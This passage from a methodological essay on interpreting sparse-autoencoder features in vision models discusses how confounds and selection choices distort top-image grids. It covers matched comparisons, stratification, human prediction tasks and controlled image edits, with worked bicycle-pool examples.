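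A low score makes a crop more reasonable but doesn't prove it is fair. Shifting an image by one patch removes only a thin strip, while a tight crop can remove almost everything. The feature that needs both spilled pills and a frowning face could have a low score, because both would usually remain in the two shifted crops. The score also ignores changes in strength, because the researchers scale both maps to the same total. If a feature's activation fell by half everywhere, its score would still be zero.

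To test a crop, a researcher can run it through the network and report its activation beside that of the original image. If a crop of a bicycle's wheel activates the feature as much as the full photograph did, it is a fair illustration. If the activation drops sharply, the feature may need something outside the crop. A drop is harder to interpret when the crop is enlarged to fill the frame, because the wheel gets bigger too. Placing the crop on a plain canvas at its original size avoids this problem. The patch with the strongest activation may also be the wrong place to crop, since the evidence that activates it can be elsewhere in the image.

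### Which features get printed

A researcher with thousands of features can print only a few, and the most coherent image grids make the best figures. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) used bird photographs labelled with attributes such as throat colour to search for SAE features with high "concept coverage", meaning that the same attributes kept appearing among the top images. They then showed two features. One was active mostly for gulls, including 29 of 30 Western Gulls, and its top images shared a grey upper side and a white underside. The top images for the other shared a white throat and black eyes.

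Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the SAE's features capture meaningful visual concepts. The two examples show that such features exist, but they are weak evidence about the rest, because the search would favour coherent grids even if most features lacked them. The attributes describe the birds, not their surroundings. Gull photographs often show sea or sky, so a background confound could go unnoticed however high the concept coverage was. The coverage of every feature, or of a random sample, would be better evidence.

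Automatic filters can also favour certain kinds of feature. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) divides each image into a 4 × 4 grid and keeps only features that are active in more than 320 cells across the image pool. It then ranks these features by their average activation over all images and explains the top 200. A feature for a watermark that always fits in one cell would need to be active in more than 320 images to pass the first step, and would probably rank low in the second. Features for lettering could therefore seem rarer in the network than they are.

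The best features to show also depend on the question. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The most strongly activated feature in the pictures was one for trains. It probably describes the pictures sensibly, but it does not explain how the classifier tells the two kinds of car apart.

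Random selection avoids many of these problems. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of text features, draws features at random and keeps those whose highest activation passes a stated threshold. According to its title, choices made in the procedure account for most of the variation in explanation scores. Researchers with a good reason to study particular features can add a random comparison group. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares 100 random active features with the 100 whose removal damages the model most.

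Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that someone can deliberately alter a model's top images.

### What a published grid should disclose

Bender and colleagues set a good example of disclosure, although their figures show edited photographs, not top images. Their method changes one property of a photograph, such as hair colour, to see whether that changes a classifier's output. Their appendix shows 16 photographs drawn at random from 200, with every edit by every method they compared, including the failures. They also give the seed, a number that lets anyone repeat the draw.

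The main text shows only four of these photographs. The caption says that the researchers chose them as examples in which their method changed the classifier's answer, and it directs readers to the full set. Across the whole test, the method succeeded on 58.9% of photographs, counting only changes that a second classifier confirmed. The four examples alone would have made the method look much more successful. The caption of another figure says that the researchers chose its examples by eye.

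Even with a fixed random seed, a researcher could hand-pick images by trying several seeds and publishing the most attractive result. Choosing the seed before looking at any images avoids this.

For a grid of example images, the caption or appendix should include:

| Choice | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Image pool | Its name, size and source, and whether the network or SAE trained on it |
| Scoring rule | Maximum, average or top-$N$ average (with $N$), and the activation of each picture |
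| Sampling rule | How many pictures come from the top and how many from each lower part of the range |
| Duplicates | The test for near-duplicates, its threshold, and how many pictures it removed from this grid |
| Crops and overlays | The size of each crop, its activation when run alone, and whether all overlays use the same colour scale |
| Hand selection | How the researchers chose the features, how many they considered, and which pictures they replaced or left out |

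## Detecting a confound without altering any image

Knowing how a researcher made a grid shows where a confound could have come from, but not whether there is one. A researcher can often check for one by comparing the grid with images left out of it, using the activations already recorded for the whole pool. The result depends heavily on which images the researcher chooses.

### Blind comparison with random images

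The simplest check compares the grid with several sets of images picked at random. Annotators count how many of the 20 images in each set have the suspected property, such as a plain background or lettering. They should not know which set is the grid, because people who expect a theme tend to find one. Some annotators in the BERT study found themes even in random sentences.

In the bicycle pool, a picture is *centred* if its subject is in the centre of a plain background. The annotators need sets of random bicycle pictures as well as sets from the whole pool. If a feature responds to all bicycles, its grid would have about as many centred pictures as a random set of bicycles. But if the annotators could compare the grid only with sets from the whole pool, the framing would look like part of what the feature responds to.

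Twenty pictures are too few to settle a close case, so the annotators could count the centred ones among the top 200. If the feature is unrelated to framing, about 140 should be centred, and the count should rarely fall outside 128 to 152. A count of 170 would suggest that the feature responds to framing or to something correlated with it.

Counts are also safer than asking annotators how sure they are of a theme. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed people the top nine images for SAE features from six vision transformers, with heatmaps and a generated picture. Some participants described the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, while others clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. Features from DINOv2 received the highest average confidence, 3.68, but ranked last of the six networks on how well the descriptions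 agreed with each other and how accurately people clicked.

### Low-activation images beside high ones

A second check compares the top images with images that have low activations. The lowest-ranked images are a poor contrast for a bicycle feature, because most of them would lack both the bicycle and the framing.

Low-activation images are more useful if they share one of the two properties. If the pool's 4,950 centred pictures without bicycles have low activations, centring alone is not enough to activate the feature. The researcher can then compare the 200 bicycle pictures that activate the feature most with the 200 that activate it least. If about 140 in each set are centred, centring probably has little effect on how strongly a bicycle activates the feature.

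Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, encountered a similar problem with content. Participants saw nine high-activation images on one side of the screen and nine low-activation images on the other, and chose which of two further images belonged with the high ones. If the low images mostly showed monkeys and one of the two further images did too, a participant could reject that one and get the right answer without knowing what the feature detected.

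To prevent this, the researchers looked up the ImageNet labels of the high images and searched for nine images with matching labels among the 400 that activated the feature least. When there were too few, they accepted broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They matched all but one of the 80 cases this way.

The control changed the scores only slightly. For neurons in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.2%. For directions found by a method related to SAEs, it rose from 83.5% to 85.1%. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so only the drop for neurons is larger than noise would likely produce, and only barely.

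This could mean that participants rarely relied on ruling out categories, but the matching was also loose. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 400 images average less than one per class, and many of the matches must have come from the broader categories. A tram, for example, might have been matched with another vehicle. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that the control had only partly worked.

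### Matched pairs

Matching whole sets still leaves many differences between individual images, so matching the images in pairs is stricter. For each of the 300 off-centre bicycle pictures, a researcher looks for a centred picture of the same kind of bicycle, from the same side and in similar light, and subtracts one activation from the other. If the framing has no effect, the differences should average about zero.

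The researcher has to choose the pairs without looking at the activations. Suppose the activations of bicycle pictures average 8, with a standard deviation of 2, regardless of framing. The top 20 would then average almost 13. If a researcher started with the centred pictures in the grid and found an uncentred partner for each, the partners would average about 8, unless the properties used for matching also affected activation. Centring would seem to add almost 5, even though the whole difference came from starting with the pictures that had the highest activations.

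Pairs chosen because they differ in activation can still suggest what to test. If two pictures look almost identical but one activates the feature far more, the remaining differences are good candidates. The researcher then needs to test them on pairs chosen in some other way.

Software can find pairs quickly by measuring how similar two images are, but most such measures are also affected by the background and layout. The pairs the software ranks as most similar would then share the property that should differ. One remedy is to compare only the part of each image that shows the bicycle. Even then, the pairs match only on what the measure captures or the researcher notices.

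### Comparing images with the same content

Where good pairs are scarce, a researcher can sort the pool by content and compare activations within each group. Suppose the bicycle feature's activation averages 8 for pictures with a bicycle and 1 for pictures without one, whatever the framing:

| | Centred | Not centred |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 700 pictures, average 8 | 300 pictures, average 8 |
| No bicycle | 4,950 pictures, average 1 | 94,050 pictures, average 1 |

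Ignoring content, the two averages are

$$\frac{700\times 8 + 4{,}950\times 1}{5{,}650} \approx 1.87 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{300\times 8 + 94{,}050\times 1}{94{,}350} \approx 1.02$$

so centred pictures seem to activate the feature more. With this many pictures, the difference of about 0.85 would easily pass a significance test. Yet it is zero among the bicycles and zero among everything else. It arises only because bicycles make up 12.4% of the centred pictures and 0.3% of the others, and a bicycle adds 7 to the activation:

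$$7 \times (0.124 - 0.003) \approx 0.85$$

The same calculation for the other two kinds of feature, again with activations of 8 and 1, shows why the groups matter:

| The feature responds to | Difference in the whole pool | Difference among bicycles | Difference among other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Centred subjects of any kind | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Bicycles, but only when centred | 0.87 | 7 | 0 |

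The whole-pool comparison gives nearly the same result for the first and last features, although the framing is a confound for the first and essential to the last. Researchers should also avoid weighting the group differences by the number of pictures in each group when averaging them. Bicycles make up 1% of the pool, so the weighted average for the last feature would be 0.07, which looks like no effect.

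The smallest effect this can detect depends on the size of the smallest relevant cell. With 700 centred and 300 uncentred bicycles and a standard deviation of 2, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 0.3.

Wrong labels can bring the confound back. If the labels miss one bicycle in ten, the group labelled as having no bicycles will contain 100 pictures with bicycles, 70 of them centred. The averages in that group become about 1.10 for centred pictures and 1.00 for the rest. This difference of 0.1 comes entirely from the labelling errors, but it would still be statistically significant because the group is so large.

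A group can also be too broad. Shops tend to photograph new bicycles against plain backgrounds, while the bicycles in street pictures are often old and dirty. If the feature responds more to clean frames, pictures with plain backgrounds will produce higher activations even though the background has no effect. Splitting the group into new and old bicycles would reveal this, but every split leaves fewer pictures to compare in each group.

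### When a group is empty

If all 1,000 bicycles in the pool were centred, the difference in average activation between centred and uncentred bicycles would be undefined. The pictures without bicycles would still show whether centred framing alone activates the feature. But they would not distinguish a feature that responds to all bicycles from one that responds only to centred bicycles, because the difference between centred and uncentred pictures without bicycles is zero for both.

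A regression can hide the gap. A researcher might fit the activation as a constant, plus an amount for a bicycle, plus an amount for the framing. With no uncentred bicycles in the pool, the fit can estimate the amount for the framing only from pictures without bicycles. For the feature that responds only to a centred bicycle, the fit would give 0 for the framing and 7 for the bicycle. It would then predict an activation of 8 for a bicycle in a busy street, where the true value is 1. The regression is built on the assumption that the framing adds the same amount whatever the content, and this pool has no pictures that could test that.

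A nearly empty group is a less serious problem. With five uncentred bicycles and the same standard deviation of 2, the margin of error would be about 1.8, and those five might be unusual in other ways.

The best reason to search a second pool is to separate the effects of content and framing, which works if the two are less closely linked there. For example, another pool of 100,000 pictures might contain 1,000 bicycles, with 5% of the bicycles and 5% of everything else centred. The average activation of the bicycle feature would then be 1.07 for both centred and uncentred pictures, so the spurious difference would disappear without anyone labelling the content. The grids would also differ much more than in the original pool. A feature that responds to all bicycles would have about one centred picture in its top 20, down from 14, whereas a feature that needs a centred bicycle would still have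 20, because the pool contains 50 of them.

Real pools are rarely so well balanced. ObjectNet comes close for rooms and camera angles, because its photographers were assigned these at random, but its objects are mostly centered. A new pool usually removes some correlations and keeps others, so the researcher has to check the property in question.

### SAE features as labels

Comparing content groups requires labels, and few image pools have them for background or camera distance. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) use SAE features for this purpose. They trained an SAE on a CLIP model's activations for ImageNet images and averaged each feature's activation over all the patches in an image. A feature's *concept strength* for a class is the mean of these averages over all the images in the class.

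A strong feature may be part of the class or may only accompany it. To tell them apart, Choi and Lim cover the region where the feature is active, then separately cover everything else, and measure how well each version still matches the class name. For each class and feature, they calculate

$$N = \operatorname{mean}_{x}\,\frac{P(x)}{P(x_{\text{rest}})}, \qquad S = \operatorname{mean}_{x}\,\frac{P(x_{\text{region}})}{P(x)}$$

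where each mean is over the images $x$ in the class, $x_{\text{rest}}$ is the image with the feature's region covered, $x_{\text{region}}$ is the image with everything else covered, and $P$ is CLIP's similarity between an image and the class name. $N$ measures how necessary the feature's region is, and $S$ how sufficient. Features with an unusually high average of the two are *target* concepts, such as a turtle's shell. The rest are *context*, such as sand. Context features whose strength is at least one standard deviation above the average for that class's context features count as *bias* concepts. The covering step does alter images, but the measure of co-occurrence does not.

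They report that about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles in ImageNet are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. A sea turtle feature would therefore have about 15 beach photos among its top 20 ImageNet images even if it does not respond to sand. Classes in the datasets they examined had an average of 2.45 bias concepts.

They also tested the method on datasets in which each class has a known companion, such as a type of background. For each companion, they retrieved ten images and counted how many contained it. The method scored 100% on two datasets, as two earlier methods had. On three versions of a harder dataset, it scored 73% to 74%, while the best earlier scores were 60% to 67%.

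Concept strength has two weaknesses as a measure of confounds. It compares a feature with other features in the same class, but not with the same feature in other classes. It could show that many bicycles have plain backgrounds, but not whether plain backgrounds are less common elsewhere in the pool. It also averages over patches, so a small watermark could easily go undetected, as it could in a ranking by mean activation.

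Choi and Lim also divide the test images in each class into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts are stronger or weaker than their averages in the training images. They compare the accuracy of 34 classifiers across these groups and find that it is highest when both concepts are strong and lowest when both are weak. A researcher could use the same groups to study a feature, taking the uncentred bicycles for the comparison from the group with a strong target concept and a weak "plain background" concept.

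### Circularity in the labels

People name SAE features from the images that activate them most. Choi and Lim, for example, have the vision-language model GPT-4o describe each feature from these images, with the active regions marked. If the images share a confound, the description may include it, and a researcher who uses the feature to look for confounds will repeat the mistake.

Suppose the SAE feature named "bicycle" responds only to centred bicycles. A researcher who used it to sort the bicycle pool would find the 700 centred bicycles but put the 300 uncentred ones in the group without bicycles. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the pool had no uncentred bicycles and that the comparison was impossible.

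Choi and Lim point out that they use the descriptions only to help people read the results, not to sort features into target, context and bias, so a wrong description cannot change the sorting. But the sorting still depends on what each feature actually responds to, and anyone who reads that turtles go with "beach" is relying on the description being right.

Labels from people can avoid this circularity. Choi and Lim checked their SAE features against six datasets that people had labelled. They picked the best feature for each attribute on the training images, then tested it on new ones. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect labels, was 0.78 for backgrounds, 0.57 for textures and 0.72 over all six datasets. Automatic captions scored 0.58 at best, but the SAE features still make enough mistakes to create false differences within groups.

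Hand-labelling 1,000 random pictures for the bicycle pool would yield only about ten bicycles, three of them uncentred. It is more practical to find candidate pictures with several unrelated methods, such as captions, an object detector and an SAE, and then check them by hand. An SAE from the same network as the feature under test may miss the same pictures as the feature, so at least one method should not depend on that network.

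### Predicting which image activates a feature

Another way to test a grid is to see whether it helps people predict the feature's activation on new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, devised the two-choice task that Colin and colleagues later adapted. They tested channels in Inception V1. Participants saw nine images on one side of the screen that activated the channel strongly, nine on the other side that activated it weakly, and two photographs in the middle, one from each end of the activation ranking. They had to choose the photograph that activated the channel strongly.

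In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right 92% (±2 points) of the time when the examples were dataset photographs, and 82% (±4 points) when the examples were synthetic images, which an algorithm had generated to activate the channel as strongly or as weakly as possible. With no examples, they were close to the 50% that guessing would give.

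A second experiment included 13 non-experts, who did about as well as the experts. Accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones.

The researchers had picked nine of the 45 channels because they looked easy to interpret and chose the other 36 at random. Accuracy was slightly higher for the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not statistically significant for photographs (p = 0.59) or synthetic images (p = 0.18). Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking is a minor concern. But with ten participants and nine hand-picked channels, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

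Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), used the task to test whether larger networks or more training data make individual neurons and channels easier to interpret. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 neurons and channels from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and had trained on between one million and 400 million images. With photographs as examples, scores were about 80% for every network, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for the oldest.

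They also made the task harder for two of the networks by keeping the same examples but taking the two test photographs from less extreme parts of the ranking, beginning with the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. They conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is quite limited.

That is plausible, but a correct description can also fail this test. Only the top 1% of the bicycle pool contains bicycles, so at the 95th percentile neither test photograph would show one, and someone who knew the feature responded to bicycles would have to guess. The researchers checked that activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top, and take this as evidence that the less extreme images belong to the same kind of behaviour, but a feature for something rare could taper in the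 same way.

### Replacing the viewer with a similarity score

People are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), automated the task. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and whose developers tuned it to match human judgements. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two test images, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between a test image and a set of examples. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

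$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ controls how confident the choice is. The final score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of test images. (The paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.16. With similarities between −1 and 1, this would keep $p$ below 0.66, yet the paper reports scores of 0.99, so the program probably divides by $\alpha$.)

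The automated scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores for individual units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the researchers could expect given the noise in the human scores. They then picked the units with the highest and lowest automated scores from two networks and tested them on 236 new participants, who found the high-scoring units easier than random units and the low-scoring units harder. They also scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that networks that classified more accurately tended to have less interpretable units.

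The program only measures whether the test image looks more like one set of examples than the other, without working out what the unit detects. That is enough to predict human scores almost as well as the noise allows. People may well do more than this, but a high score does not require it. Borowski and colleagues describe the question on their project page as which central image is more similar to those on the right. They also write in the paper that participants' correct choices often surprised them, for reasons they could not identify.

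### Scoring well with the wrong description

In all these experiments, the test images came from the same pool as the examples. Borowski and colleagues took both from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the automated score uses ImageNet's training images for both. If the examples share a confound, the strongly activating test images usually have it too, so a viewer who relies on the confound will often choose correctly.

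The bicycle pool shows how often. Imagine a viewer who sees the grid of a feature that responds to all bicycles, decides that it detects centred subjects, and ignores the bicycles. Let $h$ be the share of strongly activating test images that are centred, and $l$ the share of weakly activating ones. The viewer is right when only the strong image is centred, wrong when only the weak one is, and guesses when the two are alike. The expected accuracy is

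$$h(1-l) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[hl + (1-h)(1-l)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(h-l)$$

With $h = 0.70$ and $l = 0.05$, this is 82.5%. If 90% of the bicycles were centred, it would be 92.5%. A viewer with an entirely wrong description could therefore match the scores Borowski and colleagues measured for synthetic images and photographs. The scores alone cannot rule out that their participants relied on confounds, though this calculation does not show that they did.

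Only trials that pair an uncentred bicycle with a centred picture of something else would expose the mistake. These make up 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5%, of the total, so a participant in the 2023 experiment, who judged 40 pairs, would see fewer than one on average. More trials would give a more precise estimate of the viewer's accuracy, but that accuracy would still be 82.5%.

A 2026 study by Colin and colleagues provides direct evidence that people can do this task with little information about the feature. They repeated the task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because they could still rule out the test image that resembled the weakly activating examples.

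In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. The order reverses when each score is compared with its new baseline, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer is about 26 points above its own. The four scores are uncertain enough to make this reversal tentative, but the raw scores clearly cannot be compared directly.

Colin and colleagues propose clicking and free description as better tasks because viewers have no second image to rule out. Clicking would catch some confounds. A viewer who thought a bicycle feature responded to plain backgrounds would click on the wall and score badly. Clicking would be less effective at catching centring, since a viewer who always clicked in the middle of the picture would usually hit the subject. Free description could miss a background confound, because the researchers score each description by its CLIP similarity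 to crops from the feature's top images. A description of the background would score well if the crops showed enough of it.

A fairer version of the two-choice task would use mostly the revealing pairs, such as a bicycle in a busy street beside a teapot against a white wall. A viewer who followed the framing would then get nearly every answer wrong, while one who looked for bicycles would get them right. These pairs can come from the original pool if it has enough uncentred bicycles, or otherwise from a second pool.

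### When prediction within the pool is enough

Borowski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that strongly activating photographs have an unfair advantage when the test also uses such photographs. They reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how a network behaves on natural images. One could make a similar reply about confounds. If a shop only wants to know which pictures in its own catalogue will activate a feature, it may not matter whether a description names the cause or something that reliably accompanies it.

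This reply is reasonable for some uses, but the two-choice task can greatly overstate how well a description predicts activations, even within the pool. The bicycle pool contains 5,650 centred pictures, and only 700 show bicycles. A person who used "centred subject" to find pictures that activate the feature would be wrong 88% of the time, despite scoring 82.5% on the test. The test compares only pictures from the two ends of the ranking, where centred pictures without bicycles rarely appear as the strong choice. Anyone who relies on this reply should also test the description on random pictures from the whole pool.

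The reply works better for a description that is correct but too narrow. "A bicycle centred on a plain background" would pick out 700 pictures, all with bicycles, but miss the other 300. It would miss no bicycles in a shop's catalogue that contains only studio photographs.

A feature that responds to all bicycles and one that responds only to centred bicycles would both have passed a prediction test on the old catalogue. They differ once the shop adds photographs of customers riding in the street. The first will still respond to these off-centre bicycles, contrary to the narrow description. The second will miss them, and a shop that had called it a bicycle feature would have no warning.

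## Editing images to test what the feature responds to

The shop could have found out in advance by pasting one of its catalogue bicycles into a street photograph. If the feature's activation dropped sharply, the plain background probably mattered. Editing can produce pictures that the image pool lacks, and it allows close comparisons because the original and the copy show the same bicycle from the same side. But an edit nearly always changes something besides the property being tested, so the researcher also has to measure how much the editing itself affected the activation.

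### Planning the experiment

The researcher first lists the properties that the example images share and writes down the activation that each explanation predicts, as in the table of four explanations for the bicycle-shop posters. This is done before the test because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a description that fits them. The researcher also has to choose the scoring rule beforehand, because shrinking a bicycle lowers the mean activation over all patches. The researcher then changes each property independently of the others in many photographs and records the activation of every version.

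Editing the top 20 images has the same drawback as building matched pairs from them. Their activations are high partly because of lucky details, such as an exact angle or shade, and almost any edit disturbs those details. In the matched-pair example, bicycle pictures averaged 8 and the top 20 averaged almost 13. An edit that scrambled half of the variation would lower the top 20's average to about 10.5, even if the edited property had no effect. Editing randomly chosen bicycle pictures avoids this problem.

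*Control edits* deal with it too. A control edit disturbs the picture in the same way as the real edit but leaves the property alone. To test lettering, for example, a researcher could paint over the word in one copy and an equally large piece of blank wall in another. If $a$ is the activation, the effect of the lettering over $n$ photographs is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[a\big(x_i^{\text{control}}\big) - a\big(x_i^{\text{edit}}\big)\Big]$$

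The formula does not include the original photograph. If painting over the word lowers the activation by 0.5 and painting over the wall lowers it by 0.4, the lettering accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.5 decrease.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) uses a paired edit to test a network that plans a car's path. The researchers changed a traffic light from green to red in the front camera's picture and kept the car's recent movements and intended route the same. A small set of SAE features changed sharply, and the planned path changed from driving forward to stopping. Because the other inputs stayed the same, the features must have responded to something in the edited picture. They probably responded to the red light, but the edit could also have altered the brightness or sharpness around it. The researchers displayed the five features that changed most, but such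 a list could be made for any edit. Recolouring a shop sign by the same amount would show how much features change when an edit has nothing to do with traffic.

### What each edit leaves behind

Every kind of edit has its own side effects, and a good control edit has the same ones:

| Edit | What else changes | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the object | Fine detail disappears and new background fills the gap | Shrink the object, enlarge it again and paste it back |
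| Move the object | Cut edges, a filled-in hole and a missing shadow | Cut the object out, paste it back in place, and fill a similar hole elsewhere |
| Change the background | A thin rim of the old background and mismatched light | Paste the object onto another background of the same kind |
| Remove the lettering | A smooth area where the letters were | Smooth an equal area without lettering |
| Replace the lettering | A new typeface, colour or sharpness | Retype the original word with the same tool |

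Shrinking an object in an image only roughly imitates moving the camera away, because moving the camera also changes the perspective. In a close-up of a bicycle, for example, the front wheel looks large compared with the back one. If the activation stays the same when the object shrinks, the object's size in the frame has little effect, but the perspective of a close view could still matter.

In a vision transformer, moving an object by half a patch changes how the patch grid divides it, which can by itself change the feature's activation. Moving the object by a whole number of patches avoids this.

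Retyping the original word is a useful control because it keeps the spelling and meaning the same. If the activation falls as much after retyping "BICYCLE" as after replacing it with a nonsense word, the new letters' appearance probably caused the drop.

Image editors that follow written instructions make these edits quickly, but they often change more than they should. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which tests the explanations vision-language models give for their answers, includes a check for this. A detector and a second program outline the region the instruction concerns, using the edited image if the editor added something and the original if it altered or removed something. The check accepts the edit only if enough changed inside the outline and very little changed outside it, after allowing for slight shifts of the whole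 image.

This check would catch an editor that removed a shop's name and also repainted the door, but not one that removed the name and changed the colour of the sign, because both of those changes fall inside the outline. It is also little help when the edit changes the camera distance, which alters the whole picture. A researcher can look for these side effects by measuring other properties of the edited images, such as colour and sharpness, and by having someone who does not know the hypothesis list the differences between the original and edited versions.

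### Testing an object and its lettering together

Suppose a feature's example images all show a bicycle below a shop sign. The researcher makes four versions of each photograph: one with both, one with only the bicycle, one with only the lettering, and one with neither. Let $m_{11}$, $m_{10}$, $m_{01}$ and $m_{00}$ be their average activations, in that order. The effect of the object is its average effect with and without the lettering:

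$$E_{\text{object}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_{11}-m_{01}) + (m_{10}-m_{00})\big]$$

The effect of the lettering is

$$E_{\text{lettering}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_{11}-m_{10}) + (m_{01}-m_{00})\big]$$

The *interaction* is the amount by which the lettering changes the effect of the object:

$$I = (m_{11}-m_{01}) - (m_{10}-m_{00}) = m_{11}-m_{10}-m_{01}+m_{00}$$

With invented activations, three features could give these results:

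| The feature responds to | Both | Object only | Lettering only | Neither | Object effect | Lettering effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the object | 6.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the two together | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 4.7 |
| Either one | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 2.55 | 2.45 | −4.5 |

For the first feature, the bicycle adds 4.5 whether or not there is a sign. The lettering adds only 0.5, so "bicycle" is a good description. If the control edits account for the whole 0.5, the feature does not respond to the lettering at all, and the lettering would strictly be a confound.

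The other two features have the same object and lettering effects, although one needs both properties and the other needs only one of the two, no matter which. Only the interaction differs between them. A researcher who reported just the two average effects would wrongly describe both features as responding moderately to bicycles and moderately to lettering.

Removing one property at a time from the original photograph would be especially misleading for the feature that responds to either lettering or a bicycle. Its activation falls by only 0.2 without the lettering and 0.3 without the bicycle, so both properties look like confounds until the researcher removes them together and the activation drops to 1.0.

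SAEs replace negative values with zero, and this cut-off can also create an interaction. Suppose that, before the cut-off, a feature's value is −4, plus 5 if the image contains a bicycle and 5 if it contains lettering. The two contributions just add up, but after the cut-off the activations are 6 with both, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 4. "A bicycle with lettering" would still describe the images that activate this feature strongly. Recording the value before the cut-off shows whether the feature does more than add the two contributions.

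All four versions should be edited equally. If the version with both the bicycle and the word is the untouched photograph, and the version with neither has had two edits, any harm done by editing will look like an effect of the object or the lettering. In a fairer design, the researcher makes two edits in every version, replacing the bicycle with either another bicycle or a teapot, and repainting the sign with either the original word or nothing.

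Differences between photographs largely cancel, because every photograph appears in all four versions. If the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each version, 40 photographs give a margin of error of about 0.3 for the object and lettering effects and about 0.6 for the interaction. The researcher would need 160 photographs to measure the interaction as precisely as the other two effects. An interaction of 4.7 would be obvious from 40 photographs, but one of 0.5 would not be clear.

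The averages can also hide a feature that responds to one particular word. If one sign in ten says "REPAIRS" and only that word raises the activation, by 5, the average lettering effect will be 0.5, the same as if every sign raised it by 0.5. Printing the effect for each photograph shows which case applies.

### Can people predict the effect of an edit?

Someone who has learned from example images what a feature responds to should be able to predict which edits will lower its activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), using channels from nine layers of Inception V1. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. In one copy, the square was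 where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered the activation least. Participants were asked to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of reference image, or none if they were in the control group. The four kinds were nine of the channel's top dataset photographs, nine synthetic images optimised to activate it, a mixture of the two, and photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. Each condition had 50 online participants, and the analysis included only those who passed checks for attention and effort.

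| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Dataset photographs, mixture or blurred photographs | 66% to 67% |
| Optimised images | 68% in the abstract, 67% in the main text |

Guessing would give 50%, so the references improved accuracy by only six to eight points. The differences between kinds of reference were well within the margins of error of three to five points. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, so a lack of effort or expertise does not explain the low scores.

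Borowski and colleagues had measured 92% accuracy when participants were shown dataset examples and chose between two different photographs. The two scores are not directly comparable, because hiding the best square sometimes changed the activation only slightly, and participants did better when the change was larger. Still, the gap is about what we would expect if people often recognise the kind of picture that activates a channel without knowing which part of it is responsible.

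Simple rules did almost as well as the participants. Choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible was right 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area. In 58 of the 180 trials, the researchers found no clear main object and used a random choice for the object rule. Without those trials, the rule would have been right about 69% of the time. In the rest, the square that hid more of the object lowered the activation less, so a reader who named the channel after the object could well have been wrong.

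The task is a limited test for confounds. A square covers one part of the image, so it can hide a watermark but cannot change the camera distance. Its sharp edges may themselves affect the activation. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that squares of a fixed size can only roughly match the part of an image that matters, and they suggest more complex edits for later studies.

### Tracing an activation back to the image

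A researcher studying thousands of features cannot edit every plausible region of every picture. *Attribution methods* score each part of an image by how much it contributed to a number inside the network, and the researcher could use those scores to choose which regions to edit first.

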